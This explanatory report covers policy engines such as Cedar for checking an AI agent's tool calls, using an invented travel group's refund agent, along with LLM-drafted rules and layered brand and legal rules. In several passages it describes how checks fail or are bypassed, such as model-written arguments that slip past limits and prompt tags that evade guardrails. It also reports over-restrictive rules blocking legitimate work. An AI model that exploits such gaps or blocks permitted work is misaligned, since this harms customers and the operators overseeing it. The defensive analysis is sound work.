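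Cedar is an open-source language for deciding who may do what. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, developed it and now also uses it to check agents' tool calls at a gateway. A Cedar request has four parts: a principal (who acts), an action, a resource (on what) and a context (further facts). A rule starts with `permit` or `forbid` and names the requests it covers. It can add conditions with `when` and exceptions with `unless`. The invented refund rule could look like this:

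```
// R1: refunds for flights that the airline cancelled
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Booking
)
when {
  resource.cancelledByAirline &&
  context.cents > 0 &&
  context.cents <= resource.centsDue &&
  context.cents <= 50000
};

// R2: pay only the customer who asked
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Booking
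)
unless { resource.payee == context.customer };
```

The amounts are in whole cents because Cedar has no floating-point numbers, as AWS's *Limitations* explains. The booking system supplies `cancelledByAirline`, `centsDue` and `payee`, the customer who would receive a refund on that booking. The login service supplies `customer`. The agent supplies only the amount and the choice of booking.

How reliable a rule is depends on where its facts come from. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes login data, which the model cannot alter, from the arguments of a tool call, which the model writes. Yet one of its example rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and reads that date from the tool call, so an agent that supplied the wrong date could get past the limit.

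Suppose Anna Weber has logged in as customer 1042. The airline cancelled her flight and owes her €240 on booking B1. It also owes €240 on booking B2 to the other Anna Weber, customer 2077, who had a seat on the same flight.

The refund agent requests €240 on B1. The agent, the action and the type of resource all match R1. R1's conditions also hold, because the airline cancelled and the 24,000 cents requested is above zero, no more than the amount due and below the limit of 50,000. R1 therefore applies. R2 does not, because it makes an exception when the payee is the logged-in customer, and both are 1042. Since one `permit` applies and no `forbid` does, Cedar returns Allow.

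If the agent picks B2 by mistake, R1 still applies because the other Anna Weber has the same flight and the amount is the same. But the payee is now 2077 and the customer is 1042, so the exception in R2 fails and the `forbid` applies. In Cedar, a `forbid` that applies overrides every `permit`, so the decision is Deny.

Cedar also denies any request that no `permit` covers. AWS reports that it has proved this default with automated reasoning. If a customer of the budget brand cancels the evening before departure and asks for €180, neither rule applies and Cedar denies the request, even though nobody wrote a rule against goodwill refunds. The luxury brand would have to add its own `permit` to allow such refunds.

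The order of R1 and R2 doesn't matter. Cedar evaluates all the rules and checks for a `forbid` that applies before it checks for a `permit`, so a new rule can go anywhere in the list.

According to Cedar's documentation, if evaluating a rule causes an error, Cedar skips that rule. If the record for B2 had no `payee` field, for example, R2 would cause an error and Cedar would skip it. R1 would still apply, and the wrong customer would get the money. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour so that one broken rule could not block every request in a working application. Cedar does report the error, and the application can refuse the request.

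For payments, refusing is the sensible choice. The group could also repeat the payee comparison among R1's conditions, so that a missing field would leave no `permit` in force. Yu and colleagues similarly prefer preconditions for confirmations and authorisations in their own rule format, because when a fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call through while a precondition blocks it.

### Duties and exemptions

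Cedar returns only Allow or Deny. Under the invented handbook, a refund above €500 should wait for a person's approval, but R1 would not cover it. The group can handle this by permitting a different action, such as placing the refund in an approval queue.

Duties are harder to express. Suppose the group must send every customer a written confirmation within 24 hours of a refund, unless the customer has asked to be contacted only by phone. Cedar can permit the refund and the confirmation email, but it cannot require anyone to send the email.

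Joshi and colleagues built a prototype, AgenticRei, for rules like this. It uses deontic logic, the logic of what somebody may, must or must not do. Its rules can express permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. In one example, an agent's permission to install software on a managed computer comes with a duty to notify the head of information security. The prototype registers the duty with a deadline and alerts somebody if the agent misses the deadline. In another example, a payment above a threshold creates a duty to file a report with the US regulator FinCEN, and a dispensation waives the report for customers the law exempts.

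Cedar can often handle an exception to a ban, which is different from a dispensation. Joshi and colleagues describe a company that forbids exports of regulated data except for agents with a credential from a named authority. They argue that simpler engines cannot express this policy, but that seems too strong, because a policy writer could put the exception in the Cedar ban with `unless`. A separate Cedar rule can't override the ban later, though, because a `forbid` always overrides a `permit`. AgenticRei allows such an override because policy writers can state which of two rules has priority.

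AgenticRei adds the text of a duty to the tool's result and relies on the agent to act on it, with the deadline as a backstop, so registering an obligation does not guarantee that anyone will fulfil it. The prototype answers in under ten milliseconds, but it only simulates credential verification. The paper demonstrates it through worked examples and does not measure its performance on real policies. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing such rules takes expertise in both governance and logic, and that the language still lacks tools for finding conflicts before deployment.

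Those gaps are one argument for simpler languages. Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, so a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula) can answer questions about every possible request at once. AWS also considers Cedar readable enough for auditors without a technical background. The figures from Hong and colleagues also support simpler languages, since simple checks covered nearly everything that code could enforce.

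The invented travel group could use Cedar for `issue_refund` and have ordinary code send the confirmation email after each payment, which would be more reliable than reminding the agent to send it. A deontic language makes more sense when many organisations impose overlapping duties and somebody has to track which are outstanding. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes Dogwood, a separate language AWS has added for limits that depend on earlier actions.

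### Drafting rules with a language model

Most heads of customer service can't write Cedar, but a language model can draft it for them. On AWS's platform, an administrator describes in ordinary language which tools an agent may call and when, and a model translates the description into Cedar. Software then checks the draft against a schema, which lists the existing tools and fields and their types. A solver also checks for logical errors. Any errors found guide corrections to the draft.

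In an example from AWS, "less than $500" correctly becomes `context.input.amount < 500`. If the model produced the same code for "up to €500", the rule would deny a refund of exactly €500. The schema check would miss this error because the code would still be valid Cedar.

AWS says its checks significantly improve accuracy but gives no figures. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) tested their system of the same name on 200 invented cases with known correct policies. When a model wrote the policy directly, the policy permitted exactly the right requests in 66% of cases. AutoCedar reached 89% with the same model.

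AutoCedar breaks the requirements into small statements, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves each one. It then uses the approved statements to calculate which requests the policy must allow (the floor) and the most it may allow (the ceiling). A model then writes the policy, and a solver compares it with both. For the invented refund rule, the floor would include €240 on Anna Weber's own booking, and the ceiling would exclude everything above €500. If a draft left out the limit, the solver would return a counterexample, such as a refund of €501, and the model would have to tighten the rule.

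Three of AutoCedar's 200 runs did not finish, and 19 produced a wrong policy that passed every check. In all 19, the solver worked correctly but the approved floor or ceiling was wrong. In 17 of them, the floor required the policy to allow something it should have denied. The study did not evaluate how well human reviewers would do at approving floors and ceilings.

Real documents are messier than the invented cases. On 316 requests based on requirements for healthcare, course registration and conference management, direct drafting led to the right decision on 109 and AutoCedar on 268. Requests that a draft had no way to express count as failures in both figures.

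Habib and colleagues report that their system translated 95.7% of 714 policy sentences faithfully. This rate is per sentence, so it can't be compared directly with AutoCedar's 89%, which is per policy. If errors were independent, a policy of ten such sentences would be entirely correct only about 64% of the time.

### Catching the mistakes

Some drafts contain rules that cannot work. Yu and colleagues had a mid-sized open model extract rules from the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Structural defects appeared in 37% of the raw candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. One rule required customers to identify themselves before the agent used any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have started. A frontier model made fewer such mistakes, but one of its rules would have blocked every tool call by the airline's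 agent.

Yu and colleagues find such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, which requires no solver or second model. They repair or discard the rules that do not fit. Only 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the shop, partly because many candidates were duplicates. With these rules in force, the share of the agent's changes to bookings and orders that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop.

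A solver catches faults that are harder to see. AWS gives the example of a refund rule for customers who are both gold and platinum members. Each customer has only one tier, so the rule can never apply, and its author meant "or". In another example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and a second forbids them under $500, so gold customers never get a refund. A solver can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, an author adds a condition to an exception, which looks stricter but allows more orders. The group could use AWS's strict mode, which rejects a new rule if the analysis finds any problem.

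None of this proves that a rule means the same as the original sentence. Habib and colleagues describe a sentence that lets users see a patient's medical identifier and a well-formed translation that gives them the whole record. In earlier work, they deliberately planted such errors, and structural tests caught only 9.2% of them.

Back-translation helps catch faulty translations. Software writes each rule out in English, and a language model checks whether the source sentence states it. Together with a few simple checks, this flagged 10.5% of the sentences for human review, catching 26 of the 31 faulty translations and missing five. About a third of the flagged sentences contained a real error, so reviewing them seems a reasonable use of a person's time.

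Replaying old conversations can expose a rule that blocks legitimate work. Yu and colleagues' system was given an instruction to check that a phone bill is overdue before requesting payment, but it produced a rule that banned requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The rule passed the structural checks, but the researchers' software flagged it because it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in recordings of successful conversations.

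A high number of blocked actions is therefore not enough to show that a set of rules is good. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule policy for a medical records agent into Cedar and replayed recorded tasks against it. In one set of ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than an earlier, hand-written set. They may be right, but they did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under these rules. They also warn that developers tend to switch off protections that interfere too often.

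Human review works best when the reviewer does not have to read code. AutoCedar shows each statement in plain English next to its source sentence, and the invented budget brand's head of customer service could review refund rules this way. The reviewer should also check the handbook for sentences that have no rule. In the simulated shop, 40 violations got past Yu and colleagues' rules, and 21 of them were violations of two policy clauses that the system had never translated into rules.

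## Varying rules by use case and brand

The refund rule in Cedar applied the same limit to every booking. A group with several products soon needs rules that differ between them, because a request can be proper in one product and wrong in another. *PluralisticBehaviorSuite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a law firm, whose assistant for clients must not give legal advice but whose assistant for lawyers has to help with difficult cases. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to criticise a company, which a general chatbot can answer but the company's own chatbot should decline.

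Ordinary safety filters don't catch requests that break only a company's own rules, because they aren't harmful in the usual sense. Varshney and colleagues wrote requests that broke the rules of invented companies and ran them through a content-moderation model, which classified nearly all of them as safe. They also sent the requests to six chat models. When the prompt didn't include the company's policy, 10% to 19% of answers clearly violated it, depending on the model. Adding the policy to the prompt lowered the highest rate to 4%.

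A single policy for the invented travel group would not suit both its budget and luxury brands. Applying the budget brand's terms to everyone would deprive luxury customers of the goodwill refunds they paid extra for, while applying the luxury brand's terms would commit the budget brand to refunds that its prices don't cover.

### What varies and what stays fixed

Brands and use cases usually differ in topics, tone, promises, spending limits, tools and data, but the whole group should share some rules in each area. The invented group might divide them like this.

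| | Budget brand | Luxury brand | Fixed for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Its own trips and fares | Also restaurants and events | Nothing about another customer's trip |
| Tone | Brief and informal | Formal | Never claims to be human |
| Promises | No goodwill refunds | May offer to consider one, up to €200 | No promise of money before the decision |
| Automatic refunds of money owed | Up to €200 | Up to €500 | None above €400, and only to the customer who asked |
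| Tools | `send_email` with fixed texts only | Also free texts, after a person has read them | No tool that is missing from the inventory |
| Data | The booking | Also saved preferences | No passport numbers in emails |

A useful way to decide who should set a rule is to ask who is affected if a brand gets it wrong. The budget brand can choose its own tone, because an irritating one annoys its own customers and can be changed the next week. The group should decide whether the payee check is required, because if the brand drops it, the money goes to strangers and the whole group has to deal with the complaints.

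The refund limits in the table also conflict, because the luxury brand wants to pay up to €500 automatically and the group allows no automatic refund above €400. Such conflicts are common when two people write rules at different times, and how they come to light depends on how the group organises its rules.

### Separate policies, templates and layers

The simplest design is a separate policy for each deployment. Suppose the invented group also lets its service staff use the refund agent. Two brands, two use cases and three markets make twelve deployments. If each needs 40 rules, the group maintains 480, even if 30 of the 40 are the same everywhere. Each policy is easy to read and test, and a mistake in one can't affect the others. But an improvement to the payee check takes twelve edits, and if somebody forgets one, that deployment keeps the old check without anyone noticing. This design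 suits products that have little in common.

A template with parameters avoids the copying. The group writes one refund rule, "pay up to the brand's limit", and keeps the limits in a table. A change to the rule applies to every brand at once, and a head of customer service can read the table without knowing Cedar. The typical mistake is a wrong value. The Cedar rule uses cents, so entering 500 for the luxury brand sets its limit to €5. Templates also tend to accumulate on/off switches. The luxury brand's goodwill refunds need one and free-text emails need another. Ten such switches allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody will test them all.

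Limits on the parameters catch some mistakes early. Model Armor, Google's service for screening prompts and responses, has "floor settings" that define minimum requirements for templates. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, developers cannot create or update a template that is less strict than the floor. If the invented group had a similar check, the luxury brand's €500 would fail when somebody tried to save it, before a customer asked for €450. Such a check does not fix older entries, though. In Model Armor, a lax template that predates the floor only triggers a warning, and only for customers on the higher tiers of Google's security service.

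The third design combines policy layers at run time, each holding the rules from one source, such as the group, a brand, a use case or a country. When a tool call arrives, the policy engine selects the layers that apply and merges their decisions. Each rule exists once and has one owner, so the group can tighten its own layer without asking the brands.

When rules are layered, nobody can read the effective policy in one place, and a mistake in the top layer affects everyone. AWS warns that one malformed guardrail identifier in an organisation-wide policy makes every call to its Bedrock model service fail across the accounts the policy covers. Extra layers can also cost money. In an example from AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), checking 1,000 characters against three guardrails counts as three units of use for each safeguard.

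A mixture is probably best for the invented group. The fixed rules belong in a group layer and the amounts in a small table of brand parameters. Only a product that works quite differently needs its own policy.

### Merging the layers step by step

In an invented example of a merge, the group layer forbids automatic refunds above €400, the budget brand's layer permits them up to €200, and the luxury brand's layer permits them up to €500. If no rule applies, the engine denies the request, as Cedar does. A denial only stops the agent from paying by itself, and a person can still approve the refund.

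A luxury customer is owed €450, and the refund agent calls `issue_refund`. The engine goes through four steps:

1. It looks up the brand that sold the trip, which is the luxury brand.
2. It selects the group layer and the luxury layer and leaves out the budget layer.
3. It evaluates both. €450 is above €400, so the group's ban applies. It is also below €500, so the luxury brand's permission applies.
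4. It resolves the conflict with an order of precedence that somebody chose in advance.

Under "forbid wins", the order Cedar uses, the engine denies the refund. Under "most specific rule wins", the engine allows it because the luxury rule covers a narrower set of cases than the group rule and so overrides it. The choice between the two orders rarely changes the result for other requests.

| Request | Group layer | Brand layer | Forbid wins | Most specific rule wins |
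|---|---|---|---|---|
| €150, budget | No rule applies | Permits | Allowed | Allowed |
| €300, budget | No rule applies | No rule applies | Denied by default | Denied by default |
| €450, budget | Forbids | No rule applies | Denied | Denied |
| €300, luxury | No rule applies | Permits | Allowed | Allowed |
| €450, luxury | Forbids | Permits | Denied | Allowed |
| €600, luxury | Forbids | No rule applies | Denied | Denied |

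The two orders give different results only for luxury refunds above €400 and up to €500. A group that tests its rules with a few typical amounts could easily miss that range. Under "forbid wins", the luxury brand's real limit is €400, although its own policy still lists €500. Its staff may keep telling customers that refunds up to €500 are automatic.

Permissions can also conflict. Suppose a staff layer permits refunds up to €300, the budget brand's layer permits them only up to €200, and an employee asks the agent to refund €250 on a budget booking. If all the rules sit in one list, permission from any layer is enough, and the agent pays. To enforce the brand's limit, the group has to require permission from every layer or write the limit as a ban on refunds above €200. The lowest applicable limit then takes effect. "Most specific rule wins" does not settle this case, because a rule for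 one brand is no more specific than a rule for one use case.

### Ceilings and defaults

Whether the €450 refund should go through depends on what the group meant by the €400 limit. If the figure is a ceiling, set because larger payments attract fraud or because the group's insurer requires it, "forbid wins" is the right rule. The luxury brand does not bear the whole loss if the limit is too high, even though it may know its customers better. The same rule suits the payee check and the ban on passport numbers in emails, because no brand has a good reason for an exception to either.

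If €400 was only a default for brands that had not set their own limit, the most specific rule should win. The people who set the luxury limit know what a typical luxury booking costs, and the brand itself pays for a more generous limit. Rules on tone, topics and office hours usually work the same way. But anyone who can write a specific rule can override a general one, so this order is only as safe as the process for approving brand rules.

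Choosing one order for everything is therefore a mistake. The invented group could mark each rule as a ceiling or a default when writing it. In Cedar, a ban always overrides a permission, so a default should not be a ban. It can instead be a value in the parameter table that a brand may replace.

### Different orders on different platforms

Cloud platforms combine layers of guardrails differently, so a company has to check which layer takes precedence on its own platform. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes guardrails for a whole organisation, for one account and for one application. All of them apply together, and where they overlap, the most restrictive control takes precedence. With Google's floor settings, if a folder and a project inside it have different floors, the project's floor applies. A project can also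 switch off inherited floors altogether. In Google Cloud's example, a folder requires a filter for malicious links and a project in it requires one for prompt injection, so the project's templates apparently no longer need the link filter. A company that wants its higher-level rules to bind every project on this platform has to restrict who may edit a project's floor settings.

On Microsoft's Foundry platform, an agent inherits its model's guardrail unless it has its own, which replaces the model's. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose guardrail checks for violence in the user's input and the final output but not in tool calls, which therefore go unscanned. A team that assigns a custom guardrail to change one setting therefore has to recreate all the others.

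These platform layers mostly contain content filters, so they would not include a refund limit anyway. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for engines that check agents' actions, is closer to what the invented group needs. It requires four orders of precedence. Two match those in the table above. A third lets any permission override any ban, which would allow the €450 refund. The default order applies the rule with the highest priority number, whether that rule allows or denies the action, so the result for the €450 refund would depend on the numbers the rule authors chose.

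The draft protects bans set at a higher level. If the invented group had a ban named `refund-cap`, the luxury brand could not replace it with a permission of the same name, even at a higher priority. But the merge procedure keeps rules with new names, so a higher-priority permission called `luxury-refunds` would match first, and the agent would pay. Under another passage in the draft, a ban from any source blocks the action, so this is probably an oversight. A company using such an engine should select the order in which bans override permissions, then test it with a differently named permission.

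Central guardrails also need protection against the teams they apply to. On AWS, a developer can tag parts of a prompt so that the guardrail checks only those parts. AWS advises administrators to set the organisation's policy to ignore these tags, because an account could otherwise use them to get around the guardrail. The sample policy in the same draft documentation has the opposite setting, so an administrator who copied it would still let accounts do this.

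### Finding out which brand applies

None of these orders helps if the engine applies the wrong brand's rules. The invented refund agent handles both brands, and a customer may well write, "I booked with your luxury brand, so please refund the €450." The model could repeat this in a tool call as `brand: "luxury"`. If the policy engine trusted that argument, a customer could choose the refund limit by naming a brand. The order date in AWS's example rule has the same weakness.

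The facts should come from systems that the model cannot write to. Refund terms depend on who sold the trip, so the engine should read the brand from the booking record. Tone depends on which website the customer is using, which the login session records. The use case depends on which software is calling, so the customer assistant and the staff tool need different credentials. (A credential that works for one brand only can carry the brand to the gateway in the same way.)

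The sources can disagree even when each is correct. For example, a customer logged in on the invented luxury brand's site may ask about an old booking with the budget brand. The assistant should then keep the luxury brand's formal tone but apply the budget brand's refund terms. A single `brand` field could not represent this, so the group needs separate fields for the seller and the website.

Such facts tend to get lost when one agent delegates to another. If the customer assistant writes "luxury customer, owed €450" in its message to the refund agent, the brand has become text written by a model. The harness should pass the session identifier separately, and the refund agent's enforcement point should look up the brand again. Even then, the refund agent still chooses the booking number. If a customer has a budget trip and a luxury trip, choosing the wrong one applies the wrong limit, and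 the payee check will still pass because both trips belong to the same person. Asking the customer to confirm the flight and date helps here too.

Microsoft warns that if the service that assembles the facts runs in the same process as the agent, a compromised agent could alter its own context. For high-security systems, the draft recommends evaluating policy in a separate process or signing the fields so that the engine can detect any change.

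### When the brand is missing

Sometimes the engine can't find a brand layer to apply. The invented group might have bought a small tour operator and imported its bookings with the brand field empty, or a new brand might go on sale before anybody has written its layer.

Like the missing payee in the Cedar example, a missing brand can stop a ban from applying. Under Microsoft's draft, a condition on a missing field counts as false. For example, the rule "deny if the brand is budget and the amount is above €200" does not apply to a €300 refund with no brand on record. If no other rule applies, the engine uses the default action, which is to allow unless the policy's author has changed it. The draft requires the engine to deny an action after an unexpected error, but a missing field does not count as one. When policy files are merged, the default comes from the most specific file. If that provision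 is read literally, a brand's file that doesn't mention a default could change the group's default from "deny" back to "allow".

As with the payee, the remedy is to make a known brand a condition of every refund permission. The invented group would send a refund with no known brand to a person, who can find out who sold the trip and correct the record. The customer can still look up their own booking, since that rule is the same for both brands, and the assistant can answer general questions in a neutral tone.

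When a case has no brand recorded, the group can't simply fall back on the strictest brand's policy, because no brand is strictest on everything. The budget brand is stricter about money, for example, but the luxury brand may be stricter about who can learn where a guest is staying. The group should also count the cases with a missing brand, because a sudden rise probably means a data feed has broken.

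### Leaving the merge to the model

Many companies put all their rules into the prompt instead of using a policy engine, so the model has to work out how the rules combine. *From alignment to access control*, a paper from IBM Research, criticises enforcement tools for handling only one policy at a time, although company applications have to satisfy many at once. Until recently, tests also covered only one policy at a time.

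COMPASS, the test by Choi and colleagues, covers eight simulated organisations, including a travel company. Each has a list of things its chatbot may do and a list of things it must not do. The researchers used language models to generate and check 5,920 requests, some plain and some disguised. Seven models answered at least 97% of the plain permitted requests properly. They correctly refused only 13% to 40% of the plain forbidden requests and 3% to 20% of the disguised ones. (The paper's abstract gives the 13–40% range for the disguised requests, but the detailed results show that it belongs to the plain ones.)

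Adding a small classifier in front of the chatbot raised the share of straightforward forbidden requests it correctly refused to about 97%. But the classifier also blocked many unusual but legitimate requests, so only 35% to 38% of these got a proper answer, compared with 80% to 97% before. In one such request, a person whose colleague had collapsed needed the cardiac unit's number. This resembles a request for a diagnosis, but the person wanted only contact details.

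*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) tests what happens when several rules apply to one request. Its framework, COPAL, uses 30 simulated companies with 882 rules in total. A model first identifies when each rule applies, which part of the answer it governs and what it requires. COPAL then selects rules that could plausibly apply in the same conversation, and another model writes a customer request that involves them. Each request comes with a "handling contract", a list of what the answer must contain and avoid. In one example, a food company's chatbot may describe products but may not give personal medical advice. When a diabetic customer asks which lunch to choose, a correct answer gives the nutritional facts without recommending a meal.

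Nine models answered 900 such requests each, and a judge model compared the 8,100 answers with the contracts. The overall error rate was 33.1%, ranging from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the researchers tested the same rules one at a time on five of the models, the error rates fell to between 2.4% and 4.2%. The longest requests caused about as many errors as the shortest, so length does not explain the difference. The number of rules alone does not explain it either, because requests with several rules that did not interact had an error rate of only 1.3%.

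Seven of the nine models had the most difficulty with prerequisites, such as verifying an identity before giving out information. Models often gave the information first. In another failure, which could have happened at the invented travel group, a customer asked for a refund on a spouse's ticket. The chatbot continued with the request when it should have required a check specific to the passenger and passed the case to staff.

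COPAL's requests are chosen to tempt a model to follow one rule and forget another, so the 33.1% failure rate is not an estimate for ordinary conversations. When the researchers had a model write requests from the raw policies without this targeting, two test models failed on only 4%. The judge's mistakes, however, make the 33.1% too low. On 200 answers that people had also labelled, it missed 30% of the errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct answers. If those rates held for the whole test, the true failure rate would be about 44%.

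The problem also seems to occur outside the test, in real traffic. Liu and colleagues had people label 1,000 conversations from one company's deployed chatbots. Several policies applied in 47.6% of them, and the error rate in these was 29.0%, compared with 9.4% where a single policy applied. Some of that difference may arise because requests involving several policies are harder in other ways too.

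COMPASS and COPAL report different results for single rules. Models failed on most forbidden requests in COMPASS but made few errors in COPAL when given one rule at a time. COPAL's newer models cannot fully explain the difference, because the older models that Varshney and colleagues tested also rarely broke a single rule in a single exchange. Scoring probably explains part of it, since COMPASS counts an answer to a forbidden request as correct only if the chatbot explicitly refuses, whereas COPAL accepts any answer that meets the contract. COPAL's comparison between single and combined rules is the more reliable finding, because it uses the same scoring for both.

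### From chatbots to agents

All three tests used chatbots without tools. Varshney and colleagues left out every rule that depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whether a physician has authorised some advice. Most of the invented refund agent's rules depend on such facts, namely the payee, the amount owed and the brand. COPAL had no customer accounts or workflow software. Each chatbot received only one company's rules, so the tests could not show whether a system serving two brands would apply the right brand's rules.

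An agent with a policy engine might do better than these chatbots. Most models did worst on a pattern that code handles well, because the engine can block `issue_refund` until the login service has confirmed the customer's identity. An agent without an engine could do worse, since it would pay out money as well as give a bad answer if it combined two rules incorrectly. The tests do not measure either effect.

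An engine also can't write the reply. In COPAL, a correct answer often gives customers part of what they asked for and withholds the rest, and denying a tool call does not produce such an answer. If the invented engine holds the €450 luxury refund, the assistant still has to explain that a person will decide, without promising the money or sending the customer away.

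## Varying rules by jurisdiction

Suppose Anna Weber, who lives in Munich, has paid €1,900 for a July package tour on the invented luxury brand's German website. On 1 June the brand cancels the tour because too few people have booked. The group company that sold it is based in Singapore, the customer assistant runs on a server in California, and Anna is on another holiday in Thailand when she asks for a refund. The policy engine can read the brand from her booking record, but it can read the applicable law there only if somebody has first worked out how to determine it.

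### Choosing the applicable law

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to make AI systems follow the law, lists several places whose law might apply to a system: where it operates or has its servers, where its developer, deployer or user is located, and where the people it affects are located. Courts have long had rules for choosing between countries' laws, but these rules don't assign one country to each customer. The facts that determine which law applies differ from one legal duty to another.

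Anna's refund normally falls under German law, wherever the server is. Under the EU's Rome I Regulation, a consumer contract is normally governed by the law of the country where the consumer lives, provided that the seller directs its business there. A German website is good evidence that the brand does. The brand can choose Singapore law in its terms, but Anna keeps the protections that German law makes mandatory. A flight sold on its own follows a different rule, under which the parties may choose from a limited list of laws, so the engine also needs the product type. Similarly, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/1024* (2026), which amends the rules on package travel, requires a seller outside the EU that directs its sales to a member state to provide security against insolvency under that state's law.

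The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers companies established in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Its limits on transfers of personal data also depend on where the recipient is. A single `country` field can't record all these locations, just as a single `brand` field couldn't record both brands for the customer with bookings at each.

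Kolt and colleagues mention real-time geolocation as one possible input, alongside information about the user or deployer and agreements that name the applicable law. The usual shortcut is to look up the location of the customer's IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection. For Anna, this would give Thailand, which has nothing to do with her contract.

A travel company would make this mistake often, because customers tend to need help while they are away. A virtual private network can also make people appear to be in a different country. When the customer assistant delegates to the refund agent, the IP address that the refund agent receives may belong to the group's own server. Even an accurate location only shows where Anna is today, but the rule in Rome I depends on where she lived when she made the contract.

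Under the new package-travel directive, two linked bookings with different traders can count as a package if the first trader passes on data that identify the traveller. The directive's recitals exclude IP addresses from these data because an IP address identifies only a device. An unexpected IP address is still a useful sign that somebody may have stolen an account, so it is a reason to verify the customer's identity, but it doesn't change the customer's refund rights.

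The invented group could use the following procedure instead:

1. Identify the duty in question, such as a refund or a data transfer.
2. Read the relevant facts from systems that the model cannot write to. For a refund, these are the customer's country of residence at the time of booking, the website that sold the trip, the selling company, the type of product and the version of the terms.
3. Look up these facts in a table that a lawyer has approved. The table may return more than one jurisdiction.
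4. If a fact is missing or two facts point in different directions, apply the default for that kind of action.
5. Log the facts, the version of the table and the result.

The default in step 4 should depend on what the agent is about to do. If the law is unclear, the assistant can still tell the customer that it is an AI and look up the customer's own trip. It should not send personal data to a country that the group hasn't approved for that customer. A refund can go ahead if the customer is entitled to it under every candidate law and it passes the usual checks. If not, a person should decide, and until then the assistant should not tell the customer that no refund is due.

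### Four duties compared

Once the group knows which laws apply, it needs to know what they require. The table compares four duties as of early December 2026. It leaves out many exceptions, so local lawyers would have to check each entry before anyone wrote code based on it.

| Duty | Germany, including EU law | Singapore | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Required since 2 August 2026, unless it is obvious | No general statutory duty | Since July 2019, a ban on using a bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell them something |
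| Automated decisions about individuals | Since May 2018, limits on fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | No general right to a human decision; official guidance since March 2024 | From 1 January 2027, notice and other duties for significant decisions in fields such as lending, housing and employment |
| Sending personal data abroad | Only on a legal basis set out in the GDPR | Only with protection comparable to Singapore's | No general ban, but contracts must bind service providers |
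| Refunds for cancelled travel | For packages, within 14 days after the contract ends | Mainly a matter of contract | Sellers of travel must return money for services they did not provide, generally within 30 days |

The EU and California treat chatbots differently, though a single notice satisfies both. In Germany, omitting a required notice breaks the EU rule even if nobody is fooled. California's law applies to deliberate deception, and a clear disclosure avoids liability. Singapore's fair-trading law could still cover an assistant that misled a buyer. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's summary, the European Commission adopted guidelines on the EU's transparency duties on 20 July. Under a related duty, providers must mark AI-generated content, and the deadline for generative systems on the market before August passed on 2 December. CADE's *EU AI Act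 transparency obligations take effect on 2 August* explains that this duty covers text as well as images, so the invented group should check whether it applies to its assistant's replies.

Automated decisions are harder to classify. The GDPR allows fully automated decisions with significant effects in some cases, such as when a contract makes them necessary, but the company must then usually let the person get a human to intervene and contest the decision. Refusing to return €1,900 that Anna is legally owed might count as a significant effect, though refusing a €180 goodwill payment probably wouldn't. The group could avoid much of this uncertainty by letting the refund agent approve refunds within its limits but having a person confirm every refusal of money a customer claims to be owed. California's new rules cover decisions about things such as loans, homes, jobs and healthcare, so they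 would not normally apply to a holiday refund.

Personal data can leave the EU before the agent calls any tool. This happens if the harness sends Anna's message and itinerary to a model in California. A gateway that inspects only tool calls would miss this transfer, so the harness needs a list of approved model locations for each group of customers. A travel company still needs to make some transfers, because a hotel in Thailand needs to know who is arriving. The GDPR has an exception for transfers that are necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned.

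The current EU refund rule comes from the 2015 Package Travel Directive. Its chapter *Changes to the Package Travel Contract Before the Start of the Package* gives travellers a full refund in certain cases, including when the organiser cancels within the time limits because too few people booked, and requires payment within 14 days after the contract ends. Travellers who cancel for personal reasons may have to pay a fee. Germany implemented the directive through the *Gesetz zur Änderung reiserechtlicher Vorschriften* (2017), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt. Amendments to the directive entered into force on 28 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Package travel* (2026). Member states have until September 2028 to adopt national rules and will apply them from 29 March 2029, so an engine that loaded the new rules now would apply them more than two years early.

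### Stating an objective once

A separate rulebook for each country would create the same maintenance problem that separate policies caused for brands. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), by three researchers at Santander's AI lab, proposes ARIA, an architecture for governing groups of AI agents in banks. ARIA would state each control objective once, in terms that do not depend on the country. A jurisdictional mapping would then translate the objective into the language of each set of laws. A third process would check the results for conflicts and pass exceptions to accountable people.

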